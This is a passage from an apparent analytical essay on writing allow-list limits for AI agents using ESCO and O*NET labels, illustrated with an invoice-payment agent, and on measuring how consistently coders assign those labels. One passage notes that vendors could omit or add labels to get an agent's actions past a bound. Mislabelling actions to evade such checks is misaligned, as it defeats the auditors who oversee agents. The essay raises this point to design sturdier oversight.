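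Occupations are more useful as context for a narrower label. For example, "check records, as a bookkeeping clerk would" excludes medical records, which "check records" alone does not. ESCO can also help a deployer notice work that the law reserves for qualified people, because it links occupations to the EU's Regulated Professions Database and, where EU law regulates them, to the relevant directive. These links show where a deployer should probably ask a lawyer before writing the bound, although the rules concern human professionals and do not settle what software may do.

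### Crossing from ESCO to O\*NET

If one party writes a bound in ESCO terms and another uses O\*NET, someone has to convert it. The European Commission and the US Department of Labor have published an official conversion table, or crosswalk. The O\*NET Resource Center's *Crosswalk Files* describes it as a link between ESCO and O\*NET's list of occupations. The crosswalk does not match ESCO skills to O\*NET tasks or work activities.

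In a blog post about the project, the European Commission explains how its staff built the table between mid-2021 and mid-2022. They adapted BERT, an older language model, to turn the title and description of each occupation into a list of numbers called a vector. They then scored each pair of occupations by the cosine of the angle between their vectors **a** and **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

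A higher score means the model treats the two descriptions as closer in meaning. For every O\*NET occupation, the software suggested the ten ESCO occupations with the highest scores. A member of the ESCO team decided how each pair was related, a second person checked the decision, and a third joined if the two disagreed. The US Department of Labor then reviewed the results, and the two teams discussed any remaining differences.

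The best of three models ranked 85% of the exact matches first. That figure measures how much searching the model saved the validators; the accuracy of the finished table depends on their judgement. The Commission also publishes a longer table that includes "related" matches, but warns that these are of lower quality because they didn't go through the second check or the American review.

An exact match means that two occupations have the same scope. Other matches are broad, narrow or close. ESCO occupations that differ in scope can't exactly match the same O\*NET occupation. Since ESCO has 3,039 occupations and O\*NET has only 1,016, at most about a third of ESCO's can have an exact match. JobTech, part of the Swedish public employment service, reports that Sweden's mapping of its own lists to ESCO has exact matches for only 22% of occupations and mostly broad matches for skills.

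A broad match is often good enough for a job search, since it may only add some less relevant vacancies. In an allow-list, replacing a label with a broader one permits extra work, while replacing it with a narrower one forbids work that the deployer meant to allow. Converting the label back may not undo the change, because the broader occupation may match several narrower ones.

Labour economists also handle imperfect matches by averaging. The Institute for Structural Research's *Occupation classifications crosswalks* (2016) provides files and code for moving O\*NET data into ISCO's groups, so that researchers can study European jobs using American ratings. If two O\*NET occupations fall into one ISCO group and score 60 and 80 for some activity, a researcher can give the group 70. According to the alphagov site, mapping O\*NET to the UK's occupations loses detail, and some occupations have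 no match or rely heavily on averages. Averaging works even less well for permissions, because there is no sensible average of "may pay suppliers" and "may not pay suppliers".

Mapping between the systems by occupation loses the most information. Suppose a German company permits its agent to use the ESCO skill of checking accounting records, and an American customer wants the same limit expressed in O\*NET terms. The company can find the occupations linked to that skill and look them up in the crosswalk. If the crosswalk leads to O\*NET's bookkeeping clerks, the company finds 28 tasks, including "Receive, record, and bank cash, checks, and vouchers". The crosswalk does not show which of them correspond to the original skill, so a person has to read them and choose.

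## What would a bound written in these terms permit?

An agent might read each supplier invoice a company receives, match it to the purchase order, post it to the ledger and schedule the payment. An accounts payable specialist does much the same work. The Association for Financial Professionals' *Accounts Payable Job Descriptions* lists matching invoices to orders, entering them in the accounting system and preparing payments among the specialist's duties. The specialist is also the main contact for suppliers with questions about payments.

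Suppose the company wants the agent to do these four steps and to email a supplier when an invoice is missing something. It wants a person to handle anything else that affects who receives money. All three classifications have labels that seem to fit, so the company could write the bound in at least six ways.

| Version | Labels in the bound | O\*NET tasks it permits | Occupations they come from |
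| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISCO unit group | 4311 Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | None directly | None directly |
| O\*NET occupation | 43-3031.00 Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks | 28 | 1 |
| Intermediate activity | Execute financial transactions | 140 | 74 |
| Detailed activities | Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data; Maintain financial or account records; Execute sales or other financial transactions | 64 to 101 | 30 to 54 |
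| Task statements | Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information; Compare suppliers' bills with bids and purchase orders to verify accuracy; Classify, record, and summarize numerical and financial data (shortened); Process invoices for payment | 4 | 3 |
| ESCO skills | Handle financial transactions; check accounting records | None directly | None directly |

### What each version lets in

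The ISCO version permits no O\*NET tasks until someone converts it to O\*NET terms, and the conversion might change what it permits. Singulariki, using the Institute for Structural Research's crosswalk, matches O\*NET's bookkeeping clerks to two ISCO groups, 4311 and 3313 (accounting associate professionals). A program that replaced 4311 with the O\*NET occupation could therefore permit work that ISCO assigns to 3313, the more skilled group.

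O\*NET lists 28 tasks for bookkeeping clerks, while Singulariki gives 30, so a bound that cites the occupation should have the task list attached. The 28 include preparing payroll, completing tax forms and banking cash, none of which the invoice agent needs, so the occupation is much too broad for it. The occupation may also leave out one of the agent's four steps, because no task plainly covers paying a supplier. The closest is "Calculate and prepare checks for utilities, taxes, and other payments".

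Singulariki's *Execute financial transactions* reports that 74 occupations perform this intermediate activity, and gives the number of tasks for the 40 occupations with the most. Those 40 have 106 tasks in total. The lowest-ranked of them have one task each, so the other 34 must also have one each, which brings the total to 140. The occupations include waiters, pharmacy technicians and gambling dealers. Bookkeeping clerks contribute a single task, "Prepare and process payroll information", so a bound written with this activity would let the invoice agent run the payroll. It would not let the agent match an invoice to an order, because O\*NET puts matching under "Evaluate the quality or accuracy of data", in another branch of the tree.

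Posting to the ledger most likely belongs in another branch, under "Maintain sales or financial records". To cover all of the agent's work at this level, the company would have to permit three intermediate activities. The one for records alone spans 41 occupations, according to Singulariki's *Maintain sales or financial records*.

The detailed activities fit the agent better, since the company can pick one for matching, one for posting and one for paying. Singulariki's *Execute sales or other financial transactions* lists 36 tasks in 21 occupations. The verifying activity has 30 tasks in 17 occupations. Two tasks, both for bank tellers, appear in both lists, so together the activities permit

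36 + 30 − 2 = 64

tasks, from 30 occupations. The activity for posting adds up to 37 more, by the count in Singulariki's *Maintain financial or account records*. The total is probably close to 101, because most O\*NET tasks fall under only one detailed activity.

The number of tasks that a bound permits is a poor guide to its risk. Even the 140 tasks of the intermediate activity are less than 1% of the 18,796 in O\*NET's May release, and most of them are harmless here because an invoice agent lacks the means to do them (converting casino chips into cash, for example). The risk comes from a few others, such as "Execute wire transfers of funds" and "Approve and pay bills", which an agent with access to a bank account might be able to do. Both fall under the activity for executing transactions, as does "Process loan applications".

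Task statements let the company choose more exactly, but no single occupation lists every task it needs. Matching order forms and recording financial data are listed under bookkeeping clerks. Singulariki's *Compare suppliers' bills with bids and purchase orders to verify accuracy* (2026) lists comparing suppliers' bills with orders under procurement clerks, with the ID 2542. O\*NET's *Job Duties Custom List 41-9012.00* includes "Process invoices for payment" among accountants' duties.

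Even a label from the narrowest level can be very broad. Task 2487, the subject of Singulariki's *Operate computers programmed with accounting software to record, store, and analyze information*, would cover most of what anybody does in an accounting system. Another bookkeepers' task, complying with laws and company policies, makes sense in a job description but is an odd thing for a bound to permit.

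ESCO's closest label for paying is "handle financial transactions". Its description, as reproduced on Nestorbot's web page *handle financial transactions*, includes company payments but also deposits, currencies and guests' accounts. The skill is essential for 36 occupations, including energy traders and bed and breakfast operators. A complete bound written in ESCO terms would also need a skill for posting to the ledger.

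Some ESCO entries look closer to the agent's work than they are. World Of Taxonomy's *accounting department processes* mentions invoices, but it describes knowledge of how an accounting department works. The occupation "billing clerk", which falls under ISCO 4311, centres on invoices, but Nestorbot's *billing clerk* describes someone who sends them to customers, whereas the agent handles invoices the company receives.

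### When an action has more than one label

An auditor has to judge particular actions, and for that the declaration needs a rule. Labels run from broad to narrow, so write x ≤ y if label x is the same as label y or falls below it in the classification. A bound B is a set of labels, and it permits every label at or below one of its members:

↓B = {x : x ≤ b for some b in B}

A coder then assigns a set of labels, c(a), to each action a. If the set has only one label, the bound permits the action when that label is in ↓B. If the set has several labels, the declaration could use either of two rules:

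- Strict: c(a) ≠ ∅ and c(a) ⊆ ↓B
- Loose: c(a) ∩ ↓B ≠ ∅

An action passes the strict rule if the bound permits all of its labels, and the loose rule if the bound permits at least one. The strict rule also requires the action to have at least one label. Otherwise it would permit any action that fits no label, because the empty set is a subset of every set, and that would defeat the purpose of an allow-list.

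One of the two teller tasks begins "Cash checks and pay out money after verifying that signatures are correct". Singulariki lists it under two activities, verifying financial data and executing transactions. Suppose a deployer permits only the verifying activity, reasoning that an agent can't do much harm by checking figures. Under the loose rule, the agent may pay out money, because one of the task's two labels is in the bound. Under the strict rule, it may not. Permitting only the verifying activity allows 30 tasks under the loose rule and at most 28 under the strict one.

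The strict rule has this effect only if the coder uses labels from the same level as the bound. If the coder records the payout as the task statement itself, c(a) has a single member, which falls below the verifying activity, and even the strict rule permits the payout. The declaration must therefore require the coder to look up all the detailed activities that O\*NET links to a task and apply the rule to those.

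A strict rule can also refuse too much. One of the bookkeeping clerks' detailed activities is "Operate computers or computerized equipment", which arguably covers everything a software agent does. If a careful coder puts that label on every action, the strict rule refuses them all until the company adds the label to the bound. Under the loose rule, adding it would permit almost anything the agent could do on a computer. A declaration is therefore incomplete unless it specifies its rule, since the same list of labels could limit the agent sensibly under the strict rule but hardly at all under the loose one.

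Vendors may also code their own agents' actions, and they have an interest in the result. A vendor could get an action past the strict rule by leaving out a label, or past the loose rule by adding a harmless one. The omission is easier to expose, because an auditor only has to find one label that clearly applies but isn't permitted. Under the loose rule, the auditor has to show that none of the permitted labels fits, which is hard when the labels are this broad. So the strict rule looks like the better default for an allow-list, even though it will block some legitimate work.

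### Five requests

Now suppose that people at the company ask the agent to do five things:

- pay an invoice that a manager has approved
- change a supplier's bank details, because an email says that the supplier has switched banks
- write a script that reconciles the ledger with the bank statement
- email a supplier to ask for an order number that is missing from an invoice
- open an account

The company would want the agent to make the payment and send the email, and to refuse the rest. The table assumes the coder labels both the purpose of an action and the means, but ignores the label for operating computers. "Undecided" means two careful coders could reach different verdicts from the same words. A single verdict in a cell holds under both rules.

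| Version | Pay approved invoice | Change bank details | Write script | Email supplier | Open account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISCO unit group | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| O\*NET occupation | Undecided | Permitted | Strict: refused. Loose: permitted | Permitted | Undecided |
| Intermediate activity | Permitted | Refused | Refused | Refused | Undecided |
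| Detailed activities | Permitted | Undecided | Strict: refused. Loose: undecided | Strict: refused. Loose: permitted | Undecided |
| Task statements | Undecided | Undecided | Refused | Strict: refused. Loose: permitted | Undecided |
| ESCO skills | Permitted | Undecided | Strict: refused. Loose: permitted | Strict: refused. Loose: permitted | Undecided |

These are judgements about wording, and a reader could dispute some of them. Still, half the thirty cells are undecided under both rules, and no version gives the company all five answers it wants.

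A bound based on ISCO group 4311 would leave unclear whether an AI agent may pay suppliers. The group's five listed tasks do not include this, but they are only examples, so the omission does not rule it out.

The activities for executing transactions plainly cover paying the invoice, and ESCO's description mentions company payments. The task statements are the most specific labels, but they are less clear. "Process invoices for payment" could mean sending the money or preparing the invoice for somebody else to pay. The company could use the procurement clerks' task "Approve and pay bills" instead, but that would also permit the agent to approve bills.

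**Changing the bank details** is the most dangerous of the five, because a thief who sends a convincing email could collect every later payment to that supplier. The O\*NET occupation permits it through task 2487, since bank details are information that the company records in its accounting software. Under the detailed activities, one coder might choose "Maintain financial or account records", which is in the bound. Another might choose the activity in Singulariki's *Maintain records of customer accounts*, which is not in the bound and doesn't quite fit, because a supplier isn't a customer. Only the intermediate activity clearly excludes the change, but an agent limited to that activity can't match invoices.

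**Writing the script.** O\*NET lists reconciling bank records as a task for bookkeeping clerks, but not writing software, so the strict and loose rules disagree about whether the occupation permits the script. O\*NET also rates occupations on broader generalized activities. The clerks' highest-rated one is "Working with Computers", which O\*NET defines to include writing software. If the bound includes these activities as well as the tasks, both rules permit the script.

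The coder also has to choose between verifying and reconciling at the level of detailed activities. O\*NET puts comparing computer printouts with handwritten journals under verifying, but comparing bank statements with canceled checks under reconciling, as Singulariki's *Reconcile records of sales or other financial transactions* shows. A script that compares a ledger with a bank statement could be coded as either, but the bound includes only verifying.

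**Emailing the supplier.** The O\*NET occupation permits this, because the clerks' general office duties include "handling routine correspondence". Three of the narrower versions cover the email's purpose (checking an invoice) but not writing to people outside the company. The strict rule therefore rules out a harmless request that the company wanted to permit. The intermediate activity also excludes it, though it might allow an email confirming a payment, because O\*NET classifies online merchants' task of emailing customers to confirm completed transactions under executing transactions.

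**Opening an account.** "Account" could mean a record for a new supplier, a bank account or a login for a supplier's website. Vault, a careers publisher, describes accounts payable specialists who set up accounts for new vendors and send them tax documents, so a reader could reasonably treat opening an account as ordinary invoice work. The agent's log would show which kind of account it opened, but the bound would still need wording to distinguish between them. ESCO's "handle financial transactions" mentions accounts, but only those of guests.

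### What the labels leave unsaid

The company could settle some of these cases by choosing different labels. Most labels would still say nothing about six things that matter for a payment:

- **System.** "Process invoices for payment" does not show whether the agent may use the accounting software, the bank's website or both.
- **Data.** To match invoices with orders, an agent has to read some records, but the label doesn't show whether it may also read salaries or other suppliers' prices.
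- **Amount.** Insurance clerks have the task "Pay small claims", which comes closer to a limit than most, but O\*NET doesn't define "small".
- **Reversibility.** The company can cancel a payment scheduled for Friday but may never recover one that has left the bank. The same label covers both.
- **Authority.** A clerk acts for a particular employer and usually has a manager who approves large payments. The task label names neither.
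- **Drafting or deciding.** "Prepare purchase orders" could mean filling in a form for someone to sign, or it could mean committing the company to buy.

These gaps come from the structure of O\*NET's task records, which have no field for a system, an amount or an approver. The classification does partly separate carrying out a payment from deciding on it. Singulariki's *Authorize financial actions* describes a detailed activity with 8 tasks in 5 occupations, which O\*NET places under "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" instead of administration. A company could leave that activity out of the bound to show that the agent doesn't approve payments. But "Approve and pay bills" also falls under the activity for executing transactions, so under the loose rule, an agent that may execute transactions may also approve bills.

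### Adding tool permissions

Labels might not need to carry any of this, because the company can set permissions on the agent's tools. For example, a payment tool can reject any amount above a cap, whatever the agent was trying to do. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined three benchmarks for agents with specialised jobs and found that fixed rules in ordinary software could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the details of a tool call. A typical business rule of this kind is that refunds above $50 require approval.

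Hong and colleagues also compared these checks with written instructions. When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The fixed checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. One explanation is that a failed check gives the agent clear feedback, so it can try a safer action.

The company could give the invoice agent these four tools:

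| Tool | What the software checks |
| --- | --- |
| Read invoices and orders | No access to payroll or other files |
| Post to the ledger | New entries only, each with an invoice number |
| Schedule a payment | A manager's recorded approval, a cap of €5,000 and the bank details already on file |
| Send an email | The supplier's address already on file |

The agent has no tool for editing supplier records, running code or opening accounts. These permissions produce the outcome the company wants for all five requests without a task label. They also supply most of the six missing details. The payment tool determines the system, the amount and the approver, and the company can delay scheduled payments by a day so that someone has time to cancel them.

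The main thing the task label adds is the purpose, which matters when one tool can serve several. The agent needs to read financial records to match an invoice, but it could use the same access to tell a curious colleague what another department spends. O\*NET lists using computerized financial information to answer questions as a separate task for bookkeeping clerks, and the company left that task out of the version with four task statements. The agent could also use the email tool either to ask for a missing order number or to bargain over a price, and a check on the address would allow both messages. O\*NET rates negotiating separately from communicating with people outside the organization, so a bound written in its terms can permit one without the other.

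This suggests using labels for purposes and tool permissions for means. Let p(a) be the set of labels that describe an action's purpose, and let T(a) be true if every tool call in the action passes its checks. The combined rule permits the action when

p(a) ≠ ∅, p(a) ⊆ ↓B and T(a) is true

The coder no longer needs a label for operating computers, because the agent's tools already determine what it can do on one. The email about the order number now passes, since its purpose is to check an invoice and the address is on file. The script fails whichever label the coder chooses, because the agent has no tool that runs code. An action must satisfy both parts of the rule, so a broad task label can't override a spending cap. Vague wording therefore does less harm than in a bound made only of labels.

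The label can also help a buyer compare products. One vendor's agent might have a tool called "create_payment_batch", while another's has a browser and a login for the bank. A shared list of tasks might show whether the two agents do the same job, which the tool names don't. If either vendor later adds a tool that edits supplier records, the buyer can ask which declared task requires it.

A company can use software to check the amount before the money leaves, but the purpose is harder to check because a tool call doesn't usually show it. A person or another AI model has to infer it from the request and the surrounding steps. Hong and colleagues point out that using AI models as judges can make violations less likely but cannot guarantee preventing them all. For the invoice agent, the purpose label may be more useful for auditing the log afterwards than for stopping an action before it happens.

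An agent with a browser and a command line is harder to bound. Its tools can do so many things that simple checks on them establish much less, so the company has to rely more on the declared purpose. The company therefore depends most on the label for the agents whose purposes are hardest to check, and it can rely on the label only if two people who read the same log would choose the same one.

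## Do different coders give the same agent work the same label?

The simplest test is to have two coders label the same agent actions separately and count the matches. If they give the same label to 84 of 100 actions, their percentage agreement is 84%. This percentage can make the labeling look more reliable than it is. When nearly all the actions belong under one label, two coders who hardly read them will still match most of the time by choosing that label.

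Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with pₑ, the agreement that the coders would reach by chance if each kept using the labels as often as before but assigned them at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 actions into "software" and "other", and each uses "software" equally often.

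| | Mostly software | Evenly split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose "software" | 82 | 42 |
| Both choose "other" | 2 | 42 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Percentage agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the first column, at least one coder chose "other" for 18 actions, and the coders agreed on only two of those. If the payments are among the 18, an auditor should worry about the payments much more than they would from the 84% alone.

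The same problem occurs in medicine, where *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%) but had a kappa of only 0.18, because 52 of those agreements were "yes". When the same 88% agreement was split evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes noticeable once one category makes up more than about 60% of cases. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the coders were careless, because the sample may have had too little variety to show whether they could tell the labels apart.

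### Coding 177,436 tools

Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, applied O\*NET to agents in *How are AI agents used?*. Stein collected 177,436 agent tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools came from 19,388 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Each server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as tools for reading or editing files.

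Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each tool's name and description, along with a summary of its server, and chose an O\*NET task in three steps:

1. It chose one of 12 broad groups, such as "Business management, finance, and customer service operations".
2. It chose one of the clusters in that group. There are 400 clusters in total, or about 33 per group.
3. It chose one of the tasks in that cluster, from about 47 on average.

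The model therefore has about 92 options for each tool instead of all 18,796 tasks. But it can't correct a mistake in the first step. If it puts a payment tool under information technology, the right finance task is no longer among its options.

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues devised this method at Anthropic to find out what people use Claude for (*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, 2025). The full list of tasks was too long for Claude to read at once, so they used software to group similarly worded tasks and had Claude propose broader tasks to cover each group. This produced a tree of 12 top-level, 474 middle-level and 19,530 base-level tasks. Claude then classified each of a million conversations by working down the tree. Stein kept the 12 top-level names but rebuilt the middle level with different software, which assigned each cluster to the group whose name was closest in meaning.

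Neither tree uses O\*NET's own levels of work activities, so Stein's figures for the 12 groups don't measure agreement on any label that a deployer could cite from O\*NET. The two trees might also put the same task in different groups, in which case two auditors using different trees could disagree on the group before either had reached a task.

### What the 78% measures

Stein recruited 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning to check the model. Six of them labelled 100 servers each and eight labelled 100 tools each, choosing from the 12 groups without seeing the model's answer. Stein also had people check several other classifications, with these results:

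| What people judged | Options | Agreement with the model | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of work, for a server | 12 | 78% | 0.32 |
| Type of work, for a tool | 12 | 74% | 0.57 |
| Whether a tool reads, reasons or acts | 3 | 81% | 0.7 |
| Whether a server is general-purpose or narrow | 2 | 72% | 0.3 |
| How far a server can make payments by itself | 5 | 83% | 0.42 |

People agreed with the model 78% of the time, while the kappa of 0.32 measures how much the people agreed with each other. Stein used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders.

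It is possible to estimate roughly how often two people agreed. The model put about two thirds of the servers under information technology. If people used the 12 groups in the same proportions, they would agree by chance about 50% of the time. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

pₒ = pₑ + κ(1 − pₑ) = 0.50 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.66

so two people would have chosen the same group for about 66% of servers. The same calculation gives about 78% for tools. People may find servers harder because one server can offer tools for different kinds of work. The figure for tools is probably the better guide for a deployment bound, since an auditor mostly judges single actions. Even so, two people would disagree about more than a fifth of the tools when choosing between groups as different as healthcare and logistics.

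Stein did not base the main results about types of work on the clusters and tasks, because O\*NET tasks are extremely specific and many tools have broader uses. For example, a tool that edits spreadsheets could help with hundreds of tasks, and its description doesn't indicate which one to choose. Stein also compared Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5, and the two models agreed less than 70% of the time at the lower levels. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may agree more often, but no model can work out a tool's purpose if the description doesn't contain it.

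A researcher can fall back on 12 broad groups and still learn that most agent tools are for software. But those groups are too broad for a deployer to set limits with, because permission for "Business management, finance, and customer service operations" would let the invoice agent run the payroll.

Handa and colleagues reported much better results at the lowest level. They checked 150 conversations by hand and judged the model's label acceptable for 95.3% at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the level of O\*NET tasks. But their reviewers judged whether the model's label was acceptable, whereas Stein's chose a label themselves. Several tasks can be acceptable for one conversation, as Handa and colleagues note, so a reviewer may approve a label they would not have chosen.

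An auditor who only reviews the labels a vendor gave its own agent's log is in the same position as Handa's reviewers, and will probably accept many labels that are merely defensible. The vendor can then choose whichever defensible label falls inside the bound. An auditor who labels a sample of actions before seeing the vendor's labels would get a more accurate picture.

### Judging tools by what they can do

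People agreed more about whether a tool reads information, reasons about it or acts on the outside world than about the type of work it is for. For individual tools, kappa was 0.7 on the first question and 0.57 on the second. A tool called "edit_file" plainly changes something, even if nobody can tell whose work it is for. The two kappas aren't exactly comparable because the questions had different numbers of options, but they support using task labels to state an agent's purposes and tool permissions to state the means it may use.

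Agreement was weaker on whether a tool is general-purpose or narrow. Stein counts a tool as general-purpose if it gives an agent access to an open environment, such as a web browser or a whole file system, and as narrow if it works only in a restricted environment, such as one company's payment service. People agreed with the model on 72% of servers, although there were only two options.

General-purpose tools also have the least informative labels. They rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the 16 months, and Stein warns that tracking the tools is not a meaningful way to classify what agents do with them. For an agent with a browser, coders would have to label what it did on each occasion, so they would need its logs.

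Stein also tried to measure how much is at stake when agents act. O\*NET scores each occupation from 0 to 100 using answers to its question about the impact of workers' decisions. Stein linked each tool to an occupation through its O\*NET task, gave it that occupation's score, and counted scores below 50 as low stakes and above 75 as high. Most tools that act were medium-stakes, but high-stakes financial occupations had more of these tools than the overall pattern predicted.

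This method is reasonable for looking for trends, but it would be a poor way to decide which actions need approval, because the score describes a whole occupation and a tool may do only the safest part of it. For example, Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions. The method also depends on the task labels that Stein considers less reliable. Stein reports that combining tasks into broad occupational groups is about as reliable as using the 12 groups, but this method scores each occupation separately.

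Stein used a scale made for payments, which runs from servers with no payment functions, through those that only show information or create a payment request, to those that execute payments directly. People agreed with the model 83% of the time. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A deployer could use this scale to state that an agent may request payments but not make them, which O\*NET's score for an occupation cannot express.

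### Why generic labels attract so much work

Coders may also disagree in a consistent direction. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis working paper, compares what workers say they use AI for with how AI companies' researchers had coded chat logs. Its survey ran four times between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 people each time. Workers gave their occupation, were shown its ten most important detailed work activities, and said which they did and which they used AI for.

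The chat logs came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Bick and colleagues calculated what share of all AI use fell under each of O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities. The table shows the largest activity in each source.

| Intermediate work activity | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit written materials or documents | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
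| Design computer or information systems or applications | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Gather information from physical or electronic sources | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 0.5% |
| Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |

The largest activity in each company's log is a different generic one. The ten largest activities account for 46% to 61% of use in the logs but 22% in the survey. The correlation between the survey and the logs is 0.34 for Anthropic, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.10 for Microsoft. The logs also correlate weakly with one another, from 0.08 to 0.38. But they rank the activities in a fairly similar order, so much of the disagreement comes from a few very large activities.

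Bick and colleagues think the main cause is that an O\*NET label combines a basic activity with the purpose it serves in an occupation. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists "Edit written materials or documents". Many others edit, but in O\*NET their editing is part of preparing a report or drafting a legal document. A coder who sees a chat but not the user's occupation tends to choose the label that describes the activity visible in the chat. For example, when an economics professor asks for help with data, the matching activity for that occupation is "Research topics in area of expertise". A coder who doesn't know the user's occupation may choose "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

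These comparisons don't isolate coder agreement, because the companies have different users and OpenAI's researchers coded single messages while the others coded whole conversations. The survey is also biased toward O\*NET's view of work, because workers could choose only from the ten activities listed for their occupation. In earlier rounds of the survey, writing was the most common basic activity people used AI for, which fits OpenAI's result. The same work can therefore be accurately described as both "editing" and "preparing a legal document".

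Different labels for the same work cause problems for an allow-list even when both are accurate. Suppose a law firm permits its agent to prepare legal documents, and the agent corrects a clause in a contract. An auditor who codes this as editing will conclude that the agent did something it wasn't permitted to do. The firm could avoid this by adding the editing label to the list, but then the agent would be allowed to edit anything, including witness statements and the firm's own invoices.

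Broader labels reduce the disagreement but don't remove it. When Bick and colleagues combined the 332 activities into 37, the correlation with the survey rose to 0.54 for both OpenAI and Anthropic but only to 0.21 for Microsoft. Combining them into nine made little difference. Bick and colleagues suggest that a framework built around basic activities, possibly one outside O\*NET, may suit chat logs.

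### One piece of work, several labels

Most of these studies give each item a single label, but one request can involve several activities. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) coded what Microsoft 365 Copilot users wanted separately from what Copilot did. The average conversation had 1.68 intermediate work activities on the user's side and 3.26 on Copilot's. If a user wants to resolve a customer's complaint, Copilot might look up a policy, summarise it and draft a reply.

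A declaration should therefore state whether coders label the user's goal, the agent's actions or both. Otherwise two careful coders could produce completely different lists. Asking coders for every label also makes a perfect match harder, which matters most under the strict rule.

The wording of the tasks adds to the difficulty. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) notes that O\*NET tasks often combine several actions, so it is hard to tell which one applies in a particular case. The paper splits the tasks into 15,989 "atomic activities", each with a verb and an object, such as "Select method". If the bookkeepers' task "Receive, record, and bank cash, checks, and vouchers" were split this way, a deployer could let an agent record cash but not bank it. However, coders would then have almost 16,000 labels to choose from, many of them similar, so it isn't obvious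 that they would agree more often.

### Ten labels in one declaration

Small disagreements add up when a declaration has several labels. Suppose a deployer describes ten kinds of work and gives each a label, and an auditor reads the same descriptions and labels them separately. If the two match 78% of the time on each label, and each match is independent of the others, the probability that all ten match is

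0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. On average they would match on about eight of the ten. For a 90% chance of matching on all ten, they would need to agree about 99% of the time on each.

The 78% is also a high estimate, because it comes from a choice between only 12 broad groups. Two AI models failed to reach 70% at the lower levels, and even at 70% the chance of ten matches out of ten is less than 3%.

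The matches are unlikely to be fully independent, though. An auditor who misunderstands what the agent is for may get most of its labels wrong. Mistakes would then be concentrated in fewer declarations, and more than 8% of declarations would match completely. That share could not exceed 78%, because any one label matches only 78% of the time.

Coders can also choose different labels and still reach the same verdict. If one coder chooses "Verify accuracy of records" and another chooses "Verify accuracy of financial information", a bound that permits both labels will permit the action either way. A deployer could permit groups of labels that coders tend to confuse, as long as everything in each group is safe. Agreement on whether an action is permitted matters most, but none of these studies measured it.

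If two auditors agreed on 99% of verdicts for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, they would still disagree on ten actions a day. That may be tolerable if the agent is sending emails, but not if it is making payments.

The deployer and the auditor could avoid most of this disagreement by using the same AI model with the same instructions. But the meaning of the bound would then depend on how that model assigns labels, so replacing the model could change which actions the bound permits. A model can also make the same mistake every time, so perfect agreement between two copies of it doesn't show that their labels are correct.

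### Would more context solve the problem?

The best reply to this evidence is that a developer declaring the limits of a known agent has much more information than Stein's coders, who had short descriptions of strangers' tools and no idea who would use them. The developer knows which customers the agent serves, which systems it can reach and why the company built it. The results of Bick and colleagues support this reply, because the information they found missing from chat logs was the user's occupation, which a developer can easily declare.

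Professional job coders with training, a manual and worked examples might also agree more often. Stein's coders were experts in machine learning, not in O\*NET, and Stein suggests having O\*NET experts validate future work.

But the declaration is for an auditor, who may not know what the developer knows. Context can help the developer choose a good label without helping the auditor understand it. The developer may also know the agent well but know little about the occupation. O\*NET's review of ways to measure AI's impact describes a similar problem, that job experts often know too little about AI and AI experts too little about the job. A developer who has never worked in accounts might not realise that "Process invoices for payment" could include sending the money.

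An experiment could settle how much context helps. Researchers could take 600 logged actions from several deployed agents, half of which the deployers want to permit and half of which they want to refuse. Each developer would write a bound in O\*NET terms and a one-page explanation of the agent's purpose, users and systems. Auditors who had never seen the agents would then decide separately whether each action was permitted. They would work in three groups:

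- one with the O\*NET labels only
- one with the labels and the explanation
- one with the explanation only

The researchers should count how often auditors reach the same verdict, and how often they permit something that the deployer wanted to refuse. The second count needs a large sample. If an auditor made no such mistakes in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Auditors should also record which labels they chose, to show at which of O\*NET's levels they disagree. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, which extends kappa to items with several labels in a hierarchy, recommends checking agreement for each category as well as overall. A good average could hide disagreement about a rare label, such as the one for approving payments.

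If the second group did much better than the first, the reply about context would be right, and a declaration would need to include the explanation. If the third group did as well as the second, the improvement would come from the explanation, and the O\*NET labels would do little to help an auditor check the bound.

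## Which digital work is missing from the lists?

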